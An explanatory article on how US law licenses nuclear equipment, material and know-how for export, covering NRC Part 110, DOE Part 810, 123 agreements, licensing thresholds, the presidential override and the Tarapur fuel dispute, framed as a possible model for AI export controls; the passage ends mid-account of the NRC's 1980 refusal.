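# US nuclear export licensing for hardware and know-how, and its use as a model for AI export controls

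## What does US law control when nuclear goods or knowledge go abroad?

US nuclear export law governs the reactors, fuel, components, designs, training and engineering advice that American companies and individuals may supply to civil nuclear programs abroad. It aims to permit peaceful trade without helping other countries develop nuclear weapons. The main statute is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as amended. Two federal agencies do most of the licensing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses exports of equipment and material, and the Department of Energy authorizes transfers of know-how. The State Department negotiates the agreements with foreign governments that the largest exports require, and the Commerce Department licenses goods that have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Because the law has different rules for equipment and know-how, it could also serve as a model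 for export controls on artificial intelligence, where chips, trained models and engineering skill reach other countries by different routes.

### One reactor sale, four offices

Suppose an American company wants to sell a power reactor to a utility in Singapore. Export law applies long before anything ships. Steptoe, a law firm that advises on nuclear construction, says companies may already be exchanging controlled information with foreign customers during feasibility studies, site assessments and bids. To pass on non-public design data for the reactor, the company's engineers need authorization from the Department of Energy under its Part 810 rules. The same rules apply later, when the company trains the plant's operators or helps with repairs.

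The NRC licenses exports of the reactor vessel, the coolant pumps and the fuel under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material*, usually called Part 110. For a reactor and its fuel, the NRC must also find that a peaceful cooperation agreement with the buyer's government covers the export. Officials call this a 123 agreement, after the section of the Act that sets its terms. The State Department negotiates these agreements. The agreement with Singapore took effect on December 12, 2024.

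Commerce controls "dual-use" goods under its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These include bulk zirconium, reactor simulators and reactor process control systems. If the company opens a training center in Singapore, the Energy Department's rules cover the instruction, while Commerce's cover the simulator.

| Office | Legal basis | What it handles | Who decides | Is a 123 agreement necessary? |
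|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Atomic Energy Act, Section 123 | The framework agreement with the buyer's government | State negotiates with Energy's concurrence; the President approves; Congress reviews | This is the agreement |
| NRC | Atomic Energy Act; 10 CFR Part 110 | Reactors, fuel-cycle plants, their specialized components, nuclear material | The NRC, with the executive branch's judgment on major exports | Yes for reactors, their main components and all but tiny amounts of special nuclear material; no for some lesser components |
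| Energy Department | Atomic Energy Act, Section 57b; 10 CFR Part 810 | Technology and assistance for foreign reactors and fuel-cycle work | The Secretary of Energy, with State's concurrence, after consulting the NRC, Commerce and Defense | No, but it counts in the decision |
| Commerce Department | EAR | Dual-use goods, software and technology | The Bureau of Industry and Security | No |

The Department of Energy's *Export Control Compliance* guide describes the same division of responsibility among the three licensing agencies, and adds that State or the Treasury may separately restrict exports to particular countries or entities.

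For some materials, the agency in charge depends on the use. The NRC normally controls depleted uranium, but State's munitions rules cover it inside a weapon, and Commerce controls it in a product that uses it only for its density. The NRC controls heavy water for use in a reactor, and Commerce controls it for other uses. Smiszek (2021), in *Nuclear Export Controls*, a guide for exporters, considers the choice of agency perhaps the most crucial decision in the process, because a mistake there undermines every later step.

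The NRC controls exports of nuclear equipment, while the Energy Department controls exports of the related know-how under Part 810. Part 810 covers know-how for the reactor vessel and what attaches to it, for the equipment that controls power in the core, and for the parts that hold or touch the coolant. The NRC's list covers nearly the same equipment, and Part 810 refers exporters to the appendices of the NRC's Part 110 for examples. The Commerce Department's EAR cover goods, software and technology together, but exclude what the NRC and the Energy Department control.

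### Why knowledge counts as well as hardware

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and civil nuclear technology can produce both. The Act covers them as *special nuclear material*, which it defines as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and anything else the NRC adds. Under Part 110, uranium counts as enriched if it contains a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium, which has about 0.711 percent. Ordinary reactor fuel is therefore special nuclear material, even though nobody could make a bomb from it as it is. *Source material*, from which special nuclear material can be made, means natural or depleted uranium, thorium, and ores that contain at least 0.05 percent of them by weight.

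The NRC measures these different substances on one scale, in "effective kilograms." For plutonium, this is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, written as a decimal. An export above 0.003 effective kilograms needs a 123 agreement. That threshold equals 1.2 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 percent, but less than 4 grams of uranium enriched to 90 percent.

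The law sorts plants by the same concern. A *production facility* makes special nuclear material by irradiating uranium in a reactor built or used for that purpose, chemically separating material from used fuel (reprocessing), or separating isotopes (enrichment). A *utilization facility* is any other reactor. The term also covers four major parts by themselves: the pressure vessel, the primary coolant pump, the machine that refuels a reactor while it runs, and a complete control rod system. Singapore's pressure vessel is therefore legally a utilization facility even when shipped alone. The steam turbine, which drives the generator, is not part of one.

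Even an ordinary power reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium as it runs, and a country with a reprocessing plant can extract the plutonium. This is why the guarantees in a 123 agreement also cover special nuclear material that the buyer produces with the exported goods.

A country that has learned to enrich uranium can produce the same material in a plant built without American parts. Section 123, as it appears in the U.S. Code, therefore extends the guarantees to any plant a country builds using "sensitive nuclear technology" it received under the agreement. The term means non-public information important to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) includes information incorporated in a facility or an important component of one, so exporting a machine can also transfer know-how.

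The parallel between goods and knowledge ends if a deal goes wrong. If a non-nuclear-weapon state tests a nuclear explosive, the United States may demand the return of the materials and equipment it supplied. This right does not cover technology, and it probably couldn't, since an engineer cannot give back what they have learned. The United States therefore has to control know-how mainly before it is transferred.

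Part 810 defines assistance and technical data broadly. In the Code of Federal Regulations, "assistance" includes instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting services. Technical data, in the definition Smiszek quotes, ranges from blueprints and manuals to algorithms and computer codes that can affect the production of special nuclear material. Part 810 does not control publicly available information or the results of fundamental research.

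*Restricted Data* is a narrower and more sensitive category. The Act defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on the use of that material to produce energy. This definition would cover much everyday reactor engineering if it did not exclude data that the government has declassified. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in the Congressional Research Service primer *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, note that Restricted Data is the only kind of nuclear information whose transfer requires a 123 agreement, and that even an agreement may not be enough to permit the transfer.

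Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's country. Export lawyers call this a *deemed export*. If our company hires a Singaporean engineer in Pennsylvania and gives her access to reactor designs, it may have made a deemed export. Part 110 has no equivalent, because it defines "export" as physically transferring equipment or material to someone in a foreign country. Part 810 does not use the phrase "deemed export" either, as Smiszek observes, but its word "transfer" has the same effect. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally authorized activities* includes a standing permission, with conditions, for technology transfers to foreign nationals who work at NRC-licensed plants, which implies that those transfers need authorization.

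### How one commission became two agencies

Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving its licensing and regulatory work to the new NRC and most of the rest to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which the Department of Energy absorbed in 1977. An older edition of Part 810 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*, lists the 1974 and 1977 reorganization statutes among the sources of its authority. Both legal tests predate the NRC and the Department of Energy. Before 1978, Section 57b allowed Americans to help produce special nuclear material abroad either under a cooperation agreement or with the Commission's authorization. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress kept this choice in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation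 Act of 1978 and gave the Secretary of Energy the power to authorize such assistance.

### What a 123 agreement contains

A 123 agreement sets the scope, duration and conditions of nuclear cooperation with another government or group of governments. The partner must guarantee *safeguards*, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. These must cover everything it receives, and any special nuclear material it makes with those supplies, for as long as it holds them, even if the agreement ends. A non-nuclear-weapon state (any country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967) must also accept "comprehensive" safeguards, which cover the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, even those unrelated to the United States. The partner must promise to put nothing it receives to explosive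 or other military use and to protect the material against theft. It needs US consent before it passes supplies on to others or enriches or reprocesses the material, and the United States must also approve where it stores plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium. The agreement must also give the United States the right to demand returns, and its conditions must extend to plants built with sensitive nuclear technology. These conditions make up the nine requirements in the statute, from which the President may grant exemptions.

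The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists 26 agreements in force, covering 50 countries, Taiwan and the IAEA. The list includes China and Russia, but Kerr and Nikitin write that these agreements authorize cooperation without guaranteeing that any will take place.

### Separate tests, in no fixed order

Section 57b makes it unlawful for anyone to take part, even indirectly, in developing or producing special nuclear material abroad without authorization. Either a 123 agreement (or a later arrangement under it) must specifically authorize the activity, or the Secretary of Energy must do so after determining that it "will not be inimical to the interest of the United States." The four offices are therefore not successive steps in one process that begins with a 123 agreement. For know-how, the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Conference* page lists such an agreement,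 a country's nonproliferation credentials, and its nuclear trade with the United States among the factors in how strictly the rules treat that country.

In 2023, for example, Singapore had no 123 agreement of its own. The Secretary of Energy could lawfully have authorized an American firm to advise a utility there on reactor designs, but the NRC had no bilateral agreement under which to license the reactor. The only fixed sequence is that an agreement must cover a reactor export before the NRC can license it. The NRC must then apply its own criteria, including whether the export would be inimical to the "common defense and security," which seems narrower than the Energy Department's "interest of the United States." Either agency can refuse even when the other has approved.

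The layers overlap in places. An agreement may itself authorize some assistance, and Steptoe notes that an NRC license can sometimes cover software or technology embedded in the hardware. Otherwise, permission from one agency does not excuse a company from another agency's rules. Part 110 expressly requires anyone using a general license, a standing permission that needs no application, to comply with other agencies' rules as well. Our company could hold a valid license for the pressure vessel and still break the law by emailing the drawings that go with it. According to Steptoe, civil liability in this field is strict, so an agency can fine the company for that email even if nobody meant to break a rule.

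## What must be in place before the NRC can license an export?

Part 110 requires a 123 agreement for the export of a production or utilization facility of any size, including the Singapore reactor, and for any export of more than 0.003 effective kilograms of special nuclear material. The executive branch must also judge that the export would not harm US security, and the NRC must find that it meets a set of nonproliferation criteria, most of which Congress enacted in 1978.

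The NRC has been revising Part 110 because Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, directed it to overhaul its regulations. The NRC says the export rule is meant to streamline the regulations on reactor equipment and materials. In March 2026 the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a web page that tracks this work, gave June 18 as the planned publication date for the final rule. As of September 1, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed August 27 as the expected date. The thresholds and procedures described here are those of mid-July 2026. The revision may have changed some of them, but it cannot change the conditions in the Act itself.

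### How much uranium needs an agreement?

For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the NRC's formula is:

effective kilograms = weight × enrichment²

The largest shipment that needs no agreement therefore weighs, in kilograms, 0.003 divided by the square of the enrichment. At 5 percent, a common upper level for power reactor fuel, this gives the 1.2 kilograms mentioned earlier. At 20 percent, where the Part 110 definition of "high-enriched" uranium begins, the limit is 0.003 ÷ 0.04, or 75 grams. At 93 percent, a level typical of weapons, it is 0.003 ÷ 0.8649, or about 3.5 grams.

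Part 110 also has a lower limit of 0.001 effective kilograms per shipment. An exporter can usually ship up to that amount under a general license, without applying. A shipment between the two limits needs its own license but no agreement.

| Enrichment | No application needed up to | Agreement needed above | Uranium-235 in the amount at left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 grams | 1.2 kilograms | 60 grams |
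| 20% | 25 grams | 75 grams | 15 grams |
| 93% | 1.2 grams | 3.5 grams | 3.2 grams |

Multiplying the uranium's weight by its enrichment gives the weight of uranium-235 in the shipment. Multiplying by the enrichment a second time makes the formula stricter for more enriched uranium, which takes less further work to turn into a weapon. A company can export 60 grams of uranium-235 without an agreement if the uranium is enriched to 5 percent, but only about 3 grams if it is enriched to 93 percent.

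These are laboratory quantities. A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of new fuel a year. At 5 percent enrichment, that is 50 effective kilograms, more than 16,000 times the threshold, so no commercial fuel contract could stay below it.

Plutonium and uranium-233 count at their full weight, so their threshold is 3 grams. Part 110 makes an exception for plutonium that is at least 80 percent plutonium-238, an isotope that manufacturers have used in cardiac pacemakers. Uranium enriched to less than 1 percent counts at one ten-thousandth of its weight, so its threshold is 30 kilograms. Natural uranium is source material, and the agreement rule does not apply to it in any amount. Large shipments still need a license, and those for a reactor must meet most of the other criteria below.

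### Which equipment needs an agreement?

An equipment export requires an agreement only if the item counts as a facility. A whole reactor does, and so do its four major components, which include the pressure vessel and the primary coolant pump. A footnote to the licensing criteria subjects these components to the same conditions as a complete reactor, even when a company ships them separately. They are the first four entries in Appendix A to Part 110, an illustrative list of reactor equipment. The later entries, such as steam generators and the structures inside the vessel, must meet fewer conditions.

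The shorter list comes from Section 109 of the Act. This section directs the NRC to identify the components and other items that matter for export control because they could contribute to nuclear explosives. Before licensing one, the NRC must find that:

- the IAEA will apply safeguards to it;
- nobody will use it in a nuclear explosive device, or in research on one;
- the buyer will not pass it to another country without US consent; and
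- the export would not be inimical to the common defense and security.

Part 110 applies the same four conditions to heavy water and high-purity graphite for reactors. Both materials slow neutrons down so that the neutrons can sustain the chain reaction.

| Condition | Reactors, their four major components, special nuclear material | Lesser components; heavy water and graphite for reactors |
|---|---|---|
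| 123 agreement | Yes (for material, above the threshold) | No |
| IAEA safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| No use in nuclear explosives | Yes | Yes |
| US consent to retransfer | Yes | Yes |
| Not inimical to the common defense and security | Yes | Yes |
| Adequate physical security | Yes | No |
| US consent to reprocessing | Yes (for material) | No |
| Comprehensive safeguards | Yes (in non-nuclear-weapon states) | No |

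Equipment that works side by side can fall under different requirements. Before its agreement took effect, Singapore could in principle have received an American steam generator if its government had given the necessary assurances, but it could not have received the coolant pump that pushes water through the generator.

The stricter rules cover much smaller items for enrichment than for reactors. The Code of Federal Regulations defines an enrichment facility to include any device capable of separating uranium isotopes and any important part specially designed for one. This makes sense because enrichment plants consist of many similar machines, and a country that obtains one machine may be able to copy it. A single reactor pump does not bring a country much closer to having its own reactor.

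### What Section 127 requires

Sections 127 and 128 set the conditions for exporting facilities, special nuclear material and source material. *Export licensing criteria*, in the government's online edition of the regulations (the eCFR), gives the NRC's version of them. Most of the criteria resemble the guarantees that a partner government gives once, when it signs a 123 agreement. Those guarantees may have to last for decades. The NRC applies the criteria to each new export, so it has to check that the guarantees cover the particular item and still hold.

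This also helped Congress in 1978 to deal with existing agreements that lacked some of the new guarantees. The Act gave a group of nations with an older agreement, in practice the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM), extra time to meet the retransfer and reprocessing conditions while it negotiated. Presidents extended that time year after year until a new agreement took effect in 1996, so even fixed statutory criteria left room for diplomacy with close allies.

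**Safeguards.** The IAEA must apply safeguards to the exported item, to earlier US exports under the same agreement, and to any special nuclear material the buyer uses in them or produces with them. The criterion refers to Article III(2) of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which members promise not to supply nuclear material or specialized equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards.

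**No explosive use.** Nobody may use the exports, or special nuclear material made with them, in any nuclear explosive device or in research on one. The word "any" means the ban applies even if a country calls the explosion peaceful, as India did with its 1974 test.

**Physical security.** The recipient country must protect the exports from theft and sabotage at least as well as the IAEA recommends in a 2011 document, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. The NRC judges the country as a whole rather than each site. It relies on written assurances from the government and on information from visits, exchanges and other sources, and it keeps its judgment under review. Once it is satisfied with Singapore's protection, for example, it does not have to repeat the full assessment for every shipment there.

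**Retransfer.** The buyer may not pass the export, or special nuclear material made from exported material, to another country without US approval. Under Section 127, the United States may approve the transfer only if the new recipient accepts the same conditions. Otherwise a buyer could remove the conditions on American fuel by selling it to another country.

The buyer also needs US approval to reprocess exported material or special nuclear material produced with it, or to alter the "form or content" of used fuel that contains such material. That wording is broad enough to include more than reprocessing, and would seem to cover cutting open a used fuel rod to examine it.

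The criterion covers what the buyer produces with exported *material*, but not what it produces with an exported *facility*. If Singapore ran its American reactor on fuel from another supplier, the criterion would not cover the plutonium produced in that fuel. A 123 agreement adds this coverage, because its reprocessing guarantee also applies to material used in or produced through American reactors.

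When an export includes know-how classed as **sensitive nuclear technology**, Section 127 extends all the conditions above to any nuclear material or equipment the recipient makes with it, much as Section 123 extends the guarantees in an agreement. The criteria in Part 110 include no equivalent provision, probably because the NRC licenses equipment and material while the Energy Department authorizes technology.

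### What Section 128 added

Section 127 requires safeguards on American exports and on what the buyer makes with them. A country could meet this requirement and still run an uninspected reactor that it had built itself. It could fuel its civil power plants with American uranium and save its own uranium and specialists for a weapons program, and inspectors at the American-supplied plants would find nothing wrong.

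Section 128 requires that, before an export to a non-nuclear-weapon state, the IAEA maintain safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities within that state's territory or under its control. A new 123 agreement must also require these "comprehensive" safeguards, but Section 128 also applied to countries whose older agreements did not contain this promise. To give those countries time to adjust, Congress applied the condition only to applications filed more than 18 months after the 1978 law, or to exports that would begin at least 24 months after it.

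The condition must be met "at the time of export," so a country that accepted comprehensive safeguards when it signed its agreement but later withdrew from them would fail. The condition does not apply to the five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), because they already have weapons programs that the IAEA does not inspect. The President may set the condition aside in a particular case, subject to review by Congress.

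It is harder to tell whether this condition has prevented proliferation. It gives countries that want American supplies a reason to accept full inspections, but that reason is much weaker for a country that can buy the same reactor from a supplier with looser terms.

### Other grounds for refusal

A country can also lose its eligibility through its conduct. Under Part 110, the NRC may not license exports of nuclear equipment or material to a non-nuclear-weapon state if the President finds that, since March 10, 1978, the state has exploded a nuclear device, ended IAEA safeguards or seriously violated a safeguards agreement. The same applies if the state has worked toward a nuclear explosive and has not made enough progress in stopping. These restrictions don't cover byproduct material, such as medical isotopes.

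Other grounds for cutting off exports apply to every country, including the nuclear-weapon states. A country loses access if it seriously violates its agreement with the United States, or if it helps a non-nuclear-weapon state toward a nuclear explosive and makes too little progress toward ending that help. With some exceptions, it also loses access if it agrees to transfer reprocessing equipment, materials or technology to the control of a non-nuclear-weapon state. The President may waive these bars after determining in writing that stopping exports would seriously damage US nonproliferation aims or otherwise endanger the common defense and security.

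Exports of weapons-usable high-enriched uranium for research reactors must meet three further conditions. The reactor must be unable to use any fuel or target (the material that a reactor irradiates to make isotopes) enriched to less than 20 percent, the recipient must promise to switch when a suitable alternative exists, and the US government must be actively developing one. An alternative is suitable if an Energy Department program has qualified it and it permits most of the reactor's planned work without a large percentage increase in operating costs.

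The eCFR also gives an exception for producers of medical isotopes in Belgium, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands. They may receive high-enriched uranium for this purpose if the reactor already uses an alternative fuel, or if its operator has agreed with the United States to switch to one when it can.

The final and broadest criterion is that the export must not be "inimical to the common defense and security," which Part 110 defines only as the common defense and security of the United States. An export could meet every specific condition and still fail this one, for example if officials had intelligence that the buyer planned to break its promises. A facility must also pose no unreasonable risk to public health and safety in the United States.

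### From application to license

The company first sends NRC Form 7 and a fee to the NRC's Office of International Programs. For a reactor, it must give the name of the foreign facility, its design power and its total dollar value. For fuel, it must give the maximum quantity and enrichment. The company must also name the parties that will receive the goods, give the dates of the first and last shipments, and describe the end use in enough detail for officials to judge whether the export is justified. One application can cover several shipments and destinations.

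The company must also disclose where the equipment or material came from, because other governments may have attached conditions to it. For instance, the United States may have made promises to Canada about Canadian uranium. If the license does not specifically authorize the export of material with such conditions, the company must either get an amendment or give at least 40 days' notice, and then wait until the NRC confirms that the foreign government consents.

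The NRC begins its own review immediately and forwards major applications to the executive branch (here, the Departments of State, Energy, Defense and Commerce). Major applications include those to export any reactor or other facility, more than one effective kilogram of high-enriched uranium, or more than 10 grams of plutonium. They also include applications for the first export of nuclear material or equipment to a particular foreign reactor and for exports connected with enrichment, reprocessing or advanced reactors.

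This list does not include an ordinary reload of low-enriched fuel for a reactor that already uses American fuel, unless the destination or a policy issue puts it there. Section 126 allows the executive branch to approve a category of exports in advance if they have no significance for nuclear explosives.

In other cases the departments consult one another, and the State Department sends the NRC their joint judgment on whether the export would be inimical to the common defense and security. The State Department must give reasons, confirm that the agreement covers the export, address whether the export meets the criteria, and report how well the buyer's country has kept to the agreement. The Act allows 60 days from receipt of the application. The Secretary of State can extend the period in the national interest, but must notify the foreign affairs committees of both houses of Congress.

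During this stage, US officials also collect assurances from the foreign government. For the Singapore reactor, they would need Singapore's written assurance on physical security and its confirmation that it accepts the export under the terms of the agreement. These promises have to come from the government because the buyer cannot make diplomatic commitments for its country.

The NRC must deny the license if the executive branch does not recommend approval. Even with that recommendation, the NRC must decide for itself whether the export meets the criteria or their equivalent. It bases this decision on "a reasonable judgment of the assurances provided" and of the other information available to the government, and need not prove that nobody will ever misuse the export.

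For a repeat export to the same country, the NRC may rely on the full findings it made for an earlier license, as long as circumstances have not changed in any important way. This saves work on regular fuel deliveries, but it depends on officials noticing important changes.

The commissioners personally review the most significant applications, which include those to export any facility, more than 5 effective kilograms of high-enriched uranium, plutonium or uranium-233, or anything that raises significant policy issues. At 93 percent enrichment, 5 effective kilograms is about 5.8 kilograms of uranium. The commissioners also review the first export of nuclear material for nuclear use to a country since March 10, 1978, which would probably include the first fuel for Singapore.

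If the NRC has not finished within 60 days of receiving the executive branch's judgment, it must explain the delay to the company in writing. An application could take about four months even if both the executive branch and the NRC meet their deadlines, and longer if the Secretary of State extends the executive branch's deadline. If the NRC cannot make the required findings, it must explain its decision publicly and send the application to the President, who may be able to override it. The executive branch can also stop an export that the NRC would allow.

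Under 10 CFR Part 110, the NRC gives public notice that it has received an application, and the public can submit written comments and petition for a hearing while the government reviews it. A hearing may be oral or consist entirely of written comments. Opponents have no automatic right to a hearing, because the NRC considers whether one would serve the public interest and help the Commission make its findings. The rules also provide for classified evidence and require unclassified statements about it, but outsiders are still at a disadvantage when a case depends on intelligence about the buyer.

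The license is narrow: it has an expiration date and allows exports only for its stated purpose. A license for equipment does not permit the export of nuclear material, so the company needs authority to export both the Singapore reactor and its fuel. The company must request an amendment if it wants to export more than the license allows, but not if only the price has changed. The NRC may suspend or revoke the license for any reason that would have justified refusing it.

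### Exports that need no application

The process above leads to a *specific license*, which the NRC issues to a named exporter. A *general license* is part of the regulations, so any exporter whose shipment fits its terms can use it. The NRC creates general licenses by rulemaking, after coordinating with the executive branch and finding that exports under them would not be inimical to the common defense and security. The government therefore makes its security judgment once for a class of exports, rather than for each sale.

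One general license covers exports of minor reactor components to 35 destinations, including Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Indonesia, the Philippines and most members of the European Union. An American manufacturer can ship a steam generator to Poland under this license and report it to the NRC. Singapore is not on the list, even though it now has a 123 agreement, so our company would have to file Form 7 to ship the same component there. A 123 agreement makes large exports possible, but does not by itself qualify a country for the general license.

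Limits on the component license prevent companies from using it to avoid the stricter process. It covers components for reactors that use ordinary or heavy water to slow neutrons, but not for research reactors above 5 megawatts of thermal power. If separate shipments would together amount to an essentially complete reactor, the company needs a facility license. The NRC could easily enforce this against one supplier, but it might have more trouble spotting the pattern if several suppliers each sent a few parts.

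Other general licenses cover small amounts of material. For special nuclear material, the limits are 0.001 effective kilograms per shipment and 0.1 effective kilograms a year to any one country. The annual limit equals 40 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 percent. For natural uranium, the usual limits are 10 kilograms per shipment and 1,000 kilograms a year. Ten "restricted" destinations, including India, Israel and Pakistan, may receive only a tenth of those amounts of natural uranium and do not qualify for the 0.001-effective-kilogram license.

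Part 110 classes Cuba, Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria as "embargoed," so nobody can export to them under a general license. An exporter can still apply for a specific license, and the executive branch must review the application.

An exporter also cannot use a general license if it knows, or has reason to believe, that someone will use the material illegally. The same applies to material for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water production or plutonium fuel, unless a 123 agreement authorizes such uses in general terms. No official examines the customer before the shipment leaves, so the exporter has to notice warning signs itself. It must generally keep its records for five years, and the NRC can inspect them. The NRC can also remove a country from a general license if conditions there get worse.

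### Must the NRC consider safety at the foreign site?

None of the criteria protects people living near the foreign plant from an accident. A dispute over a reactor in the Philippines tested whether the NRC had to consider their safety anyway. Westinghouse, the American manufacturer, wanted to export the reactor to Napot Point, on the Bataan peninsula. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, objected to the site because of the danger from earthquakes and a nearby volcano.

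The NRC decided in 1980 that it could consider effects on US territory and on the global commons, such as the oceans, but had no authority to consider health, safety and environmental effects inside the Philippines. It licensed the export. The NRDC went to court, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, obliged the NRC to examine the dangers at the site.

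In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. NRC* (1981), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the license. Judge Malcolm Wilkey found no clear instruction in the Atomic Energy Act to review the safety of foreign sites, and accepted the NRC's interpretation. He was concerned that such a review would interfere with decisions that belonged to the Philippine government. It could also slow licensing, when Congress had wanted the 1978 law to make the United States a more predictable supplier. He also held that the environmental statute did not require the NRC to prepare an impact statement on effects within the importing country, but he limited this ruling to nuclear exports.

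The argument from sovereignty is reasonable, since the Philippine government was responsible for regulating its own reactor. It is weaker if the importing country has little experience regulating nuclear power, because the site may then get no expert review. The NRC had that expertise, but the ruling let it license the export without deciding whether it would have accepted such a site in the United States. Westinghouse built the plant, but the Philippine government abandoned it in 1986 before it had produced any power.

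Part 110 now defines "public health and safety" as that of the United States. The NRC will therefore consider whether exporting the reactor to Singapore could endanger people in the United States, and leave the safety of the site to Singapore's regulators.

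## What happens when the NRC refuses a license?

The President can overrule the NRC and authorize the export. Section 126b(2) of the Atomic Energy Act gives him this power, subject to review by Congress. President Carter used it in 1978 and 1980 to send reactor fuel to India. The second time, the Senate came within two votes of stopping him.

### How the override works

Under 42 USC 2155, when the executive branch supports an export but the NRC cannot make the findings it needs to issue a license, the NRC publishes its reasons and any dissents and sends the application to the President. He may authorize the export by executive order if he determines that withholding it would be "seriously prejudicial" to US nonproliferation objectives or would "otherwise jeopardize the common defense and security." He does not have to find that the export meets the criteria the NRC applied.

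The President must then send the order to Congress and explain why the export should go ahead despite the NRC's decision. The goods cannot leave until 60 days "of continuous session" have passed. Adjournments of more than three days by either house don't count, so the wait can be much longer than two months. During this time, Congress can stop the export by passing a concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house and does not go to the President, so he cannot veto it.

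Special rules make it hard for congressional leaders to avoid a vote. According to the House Manual's *Statutory Legislative Procedures*, the foreign affairs committees have 45 days of session to report a resolution. After that, a member can introduce one and have it placed directly on the calendar. Debate cannot last more than ten hours.

The President can also authorize an export if the NRC takes too long. He may do so once 120 days have passed since the NRC received the executive branch's judgment, if he finds that further delay would be excessive and makes the usual finding about harm. If the NRC has begun public proceedings, or sent the executive branch further questions within the first 60 days, he must wait until 60 days after the proceedings end or the NRC has full answers. Otherwise, executive branch officials could answer slowly and then use the delay to bypass the NRC.

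### The separate waiver for safeguards

The President can separately waive Section 128's comprehensive-safeguards condition. The required finding is nearly the same as the one for overriding an NRC refusal, but he makes it before the NRC decides, and the waiver removes only that condition.

| | Section 128 waiver | Section 126b(2) override |
|---|---|---|
| When the President acts | Before the NRC decides | After the NRC refuses or takes too long |
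| What he sets aside | Comprehensive safeguards only; the NRC still applies its other criteria | The need for an NRC license |
| What it covers | Exports to that country, if Congress does not object; Congress reviews the first license and then roughly one a year | The applications named in the order |
| What happens if Congress disapproves | Exports to the country stop for the rest of that Congress, with some exceptions | The export in question stops |

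If Congress lets the waiver stand, the country can keep buying American supplies without accepting full inspections, but it can lose those supplies for up to two years if Congress rejects the waiver.

### Fuel for Tarapur

The Tarapur Atomic Power Station, on the coast north of Bombay, is an American-built plant. Under a cooperation agreement that ran from 1963 to 1993, the United States promised to supply all the plant's enriched uranium, and India promised to use no other fuel there. Tarapur was under IAEA safeguards, but India kept several other nuclear plants closed to inspectors.

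In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water, not from Tarapur. Senator John Glenn, the main Senate sponsor of the 1978 law, said at a U.S. Senate (1980) hearing that the United States had warned India four years before the test not to use American materials in any explosive. He called the test a prime motive for the law.

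The first dispute under the new law came within weeks. The NRC was considering an application (XSNM-1060) to export 7,638 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Tarapur, but the commissioners split 2–2 on April 20, 1978, which meant no license. Carter authorized the shipment a week later in Executive Order 12055. In his message to Congress, *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*, he pointed out that the law gave countries two years to accept comprehensive safeguards, and argued that a refusal would undermine his efforts to persuade India to do so. In July the House voted 227 to 181 against a resolution to block the export. The Senate did not vote, so the order stood.

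Two commissioners, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, worried about what India would do when the two years ended. Successive Indian governments had tied their promises on safeguards and reprocessing to a continuing supply of American fuel. If the 1978 law then cut off the fuel, India might consider itself free to do as it liked with everything already delivered. Gilinsky and Bradford thought the NRC could not treat such promises as meeting its criteria.

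They were outvoted in March 1979, when the other three commissioners approved a further shipment of about 16.8 tonnes. John Ahearne, one of the three, gave weight to the record of Prime Minister Morarji Desai, whose government he credited with turning away from nuclear weapons. But Desai left office that year, and Indira Gandhi, who had been prime minister during the 1974 test, returned to power in 1980. She declined to rule out further "peaceful" nuclear experiments.

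### Why the NRC refused in 1980

By then the NRC had two more fuel applications, each for about 19.9 tonnes, and five for replacement parts. The dispute over the fuel was partly about the meaning of "would occur" in Section 128. The section's grace period exempted applications filed by September 10, 1979, unless the first export would occur on or after March 10, 1980. Both fuel applications were filed before the September cutoff, but none of this fuel had left by March.

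The State Department argued that the words referred to the exporter's planned shipping date, so the condition did not apply. The NRC's general counsel, Leonard Bickwit (1980), called this position "not defensible" in *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act*. He noted that the executive branch had still not given its view on a 1975 application to send high-enriched uranium to South Africa. On the State Department's reading, the NRC could license that export years later without asking for full inspections. He also quoted State Department official Joseph Nye's 1977 complaint that the bill would work like a "guillotine." The question was somewhat less clear than Bickwit suggested. Two months earlier, in a case about Spain, another NRC legal office had called it "an extremely close question," although it too thought the deadline probably applied.

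The government's own delays had helped create the problem. The executive branch first recommended issuing one of the fuel licenses in March 1979. The NRC asked questions, received answers in July, and in August asked how India's change of leadership affected the analysis. The State Department did not answer until May 7, 1980, two months after the deadline.

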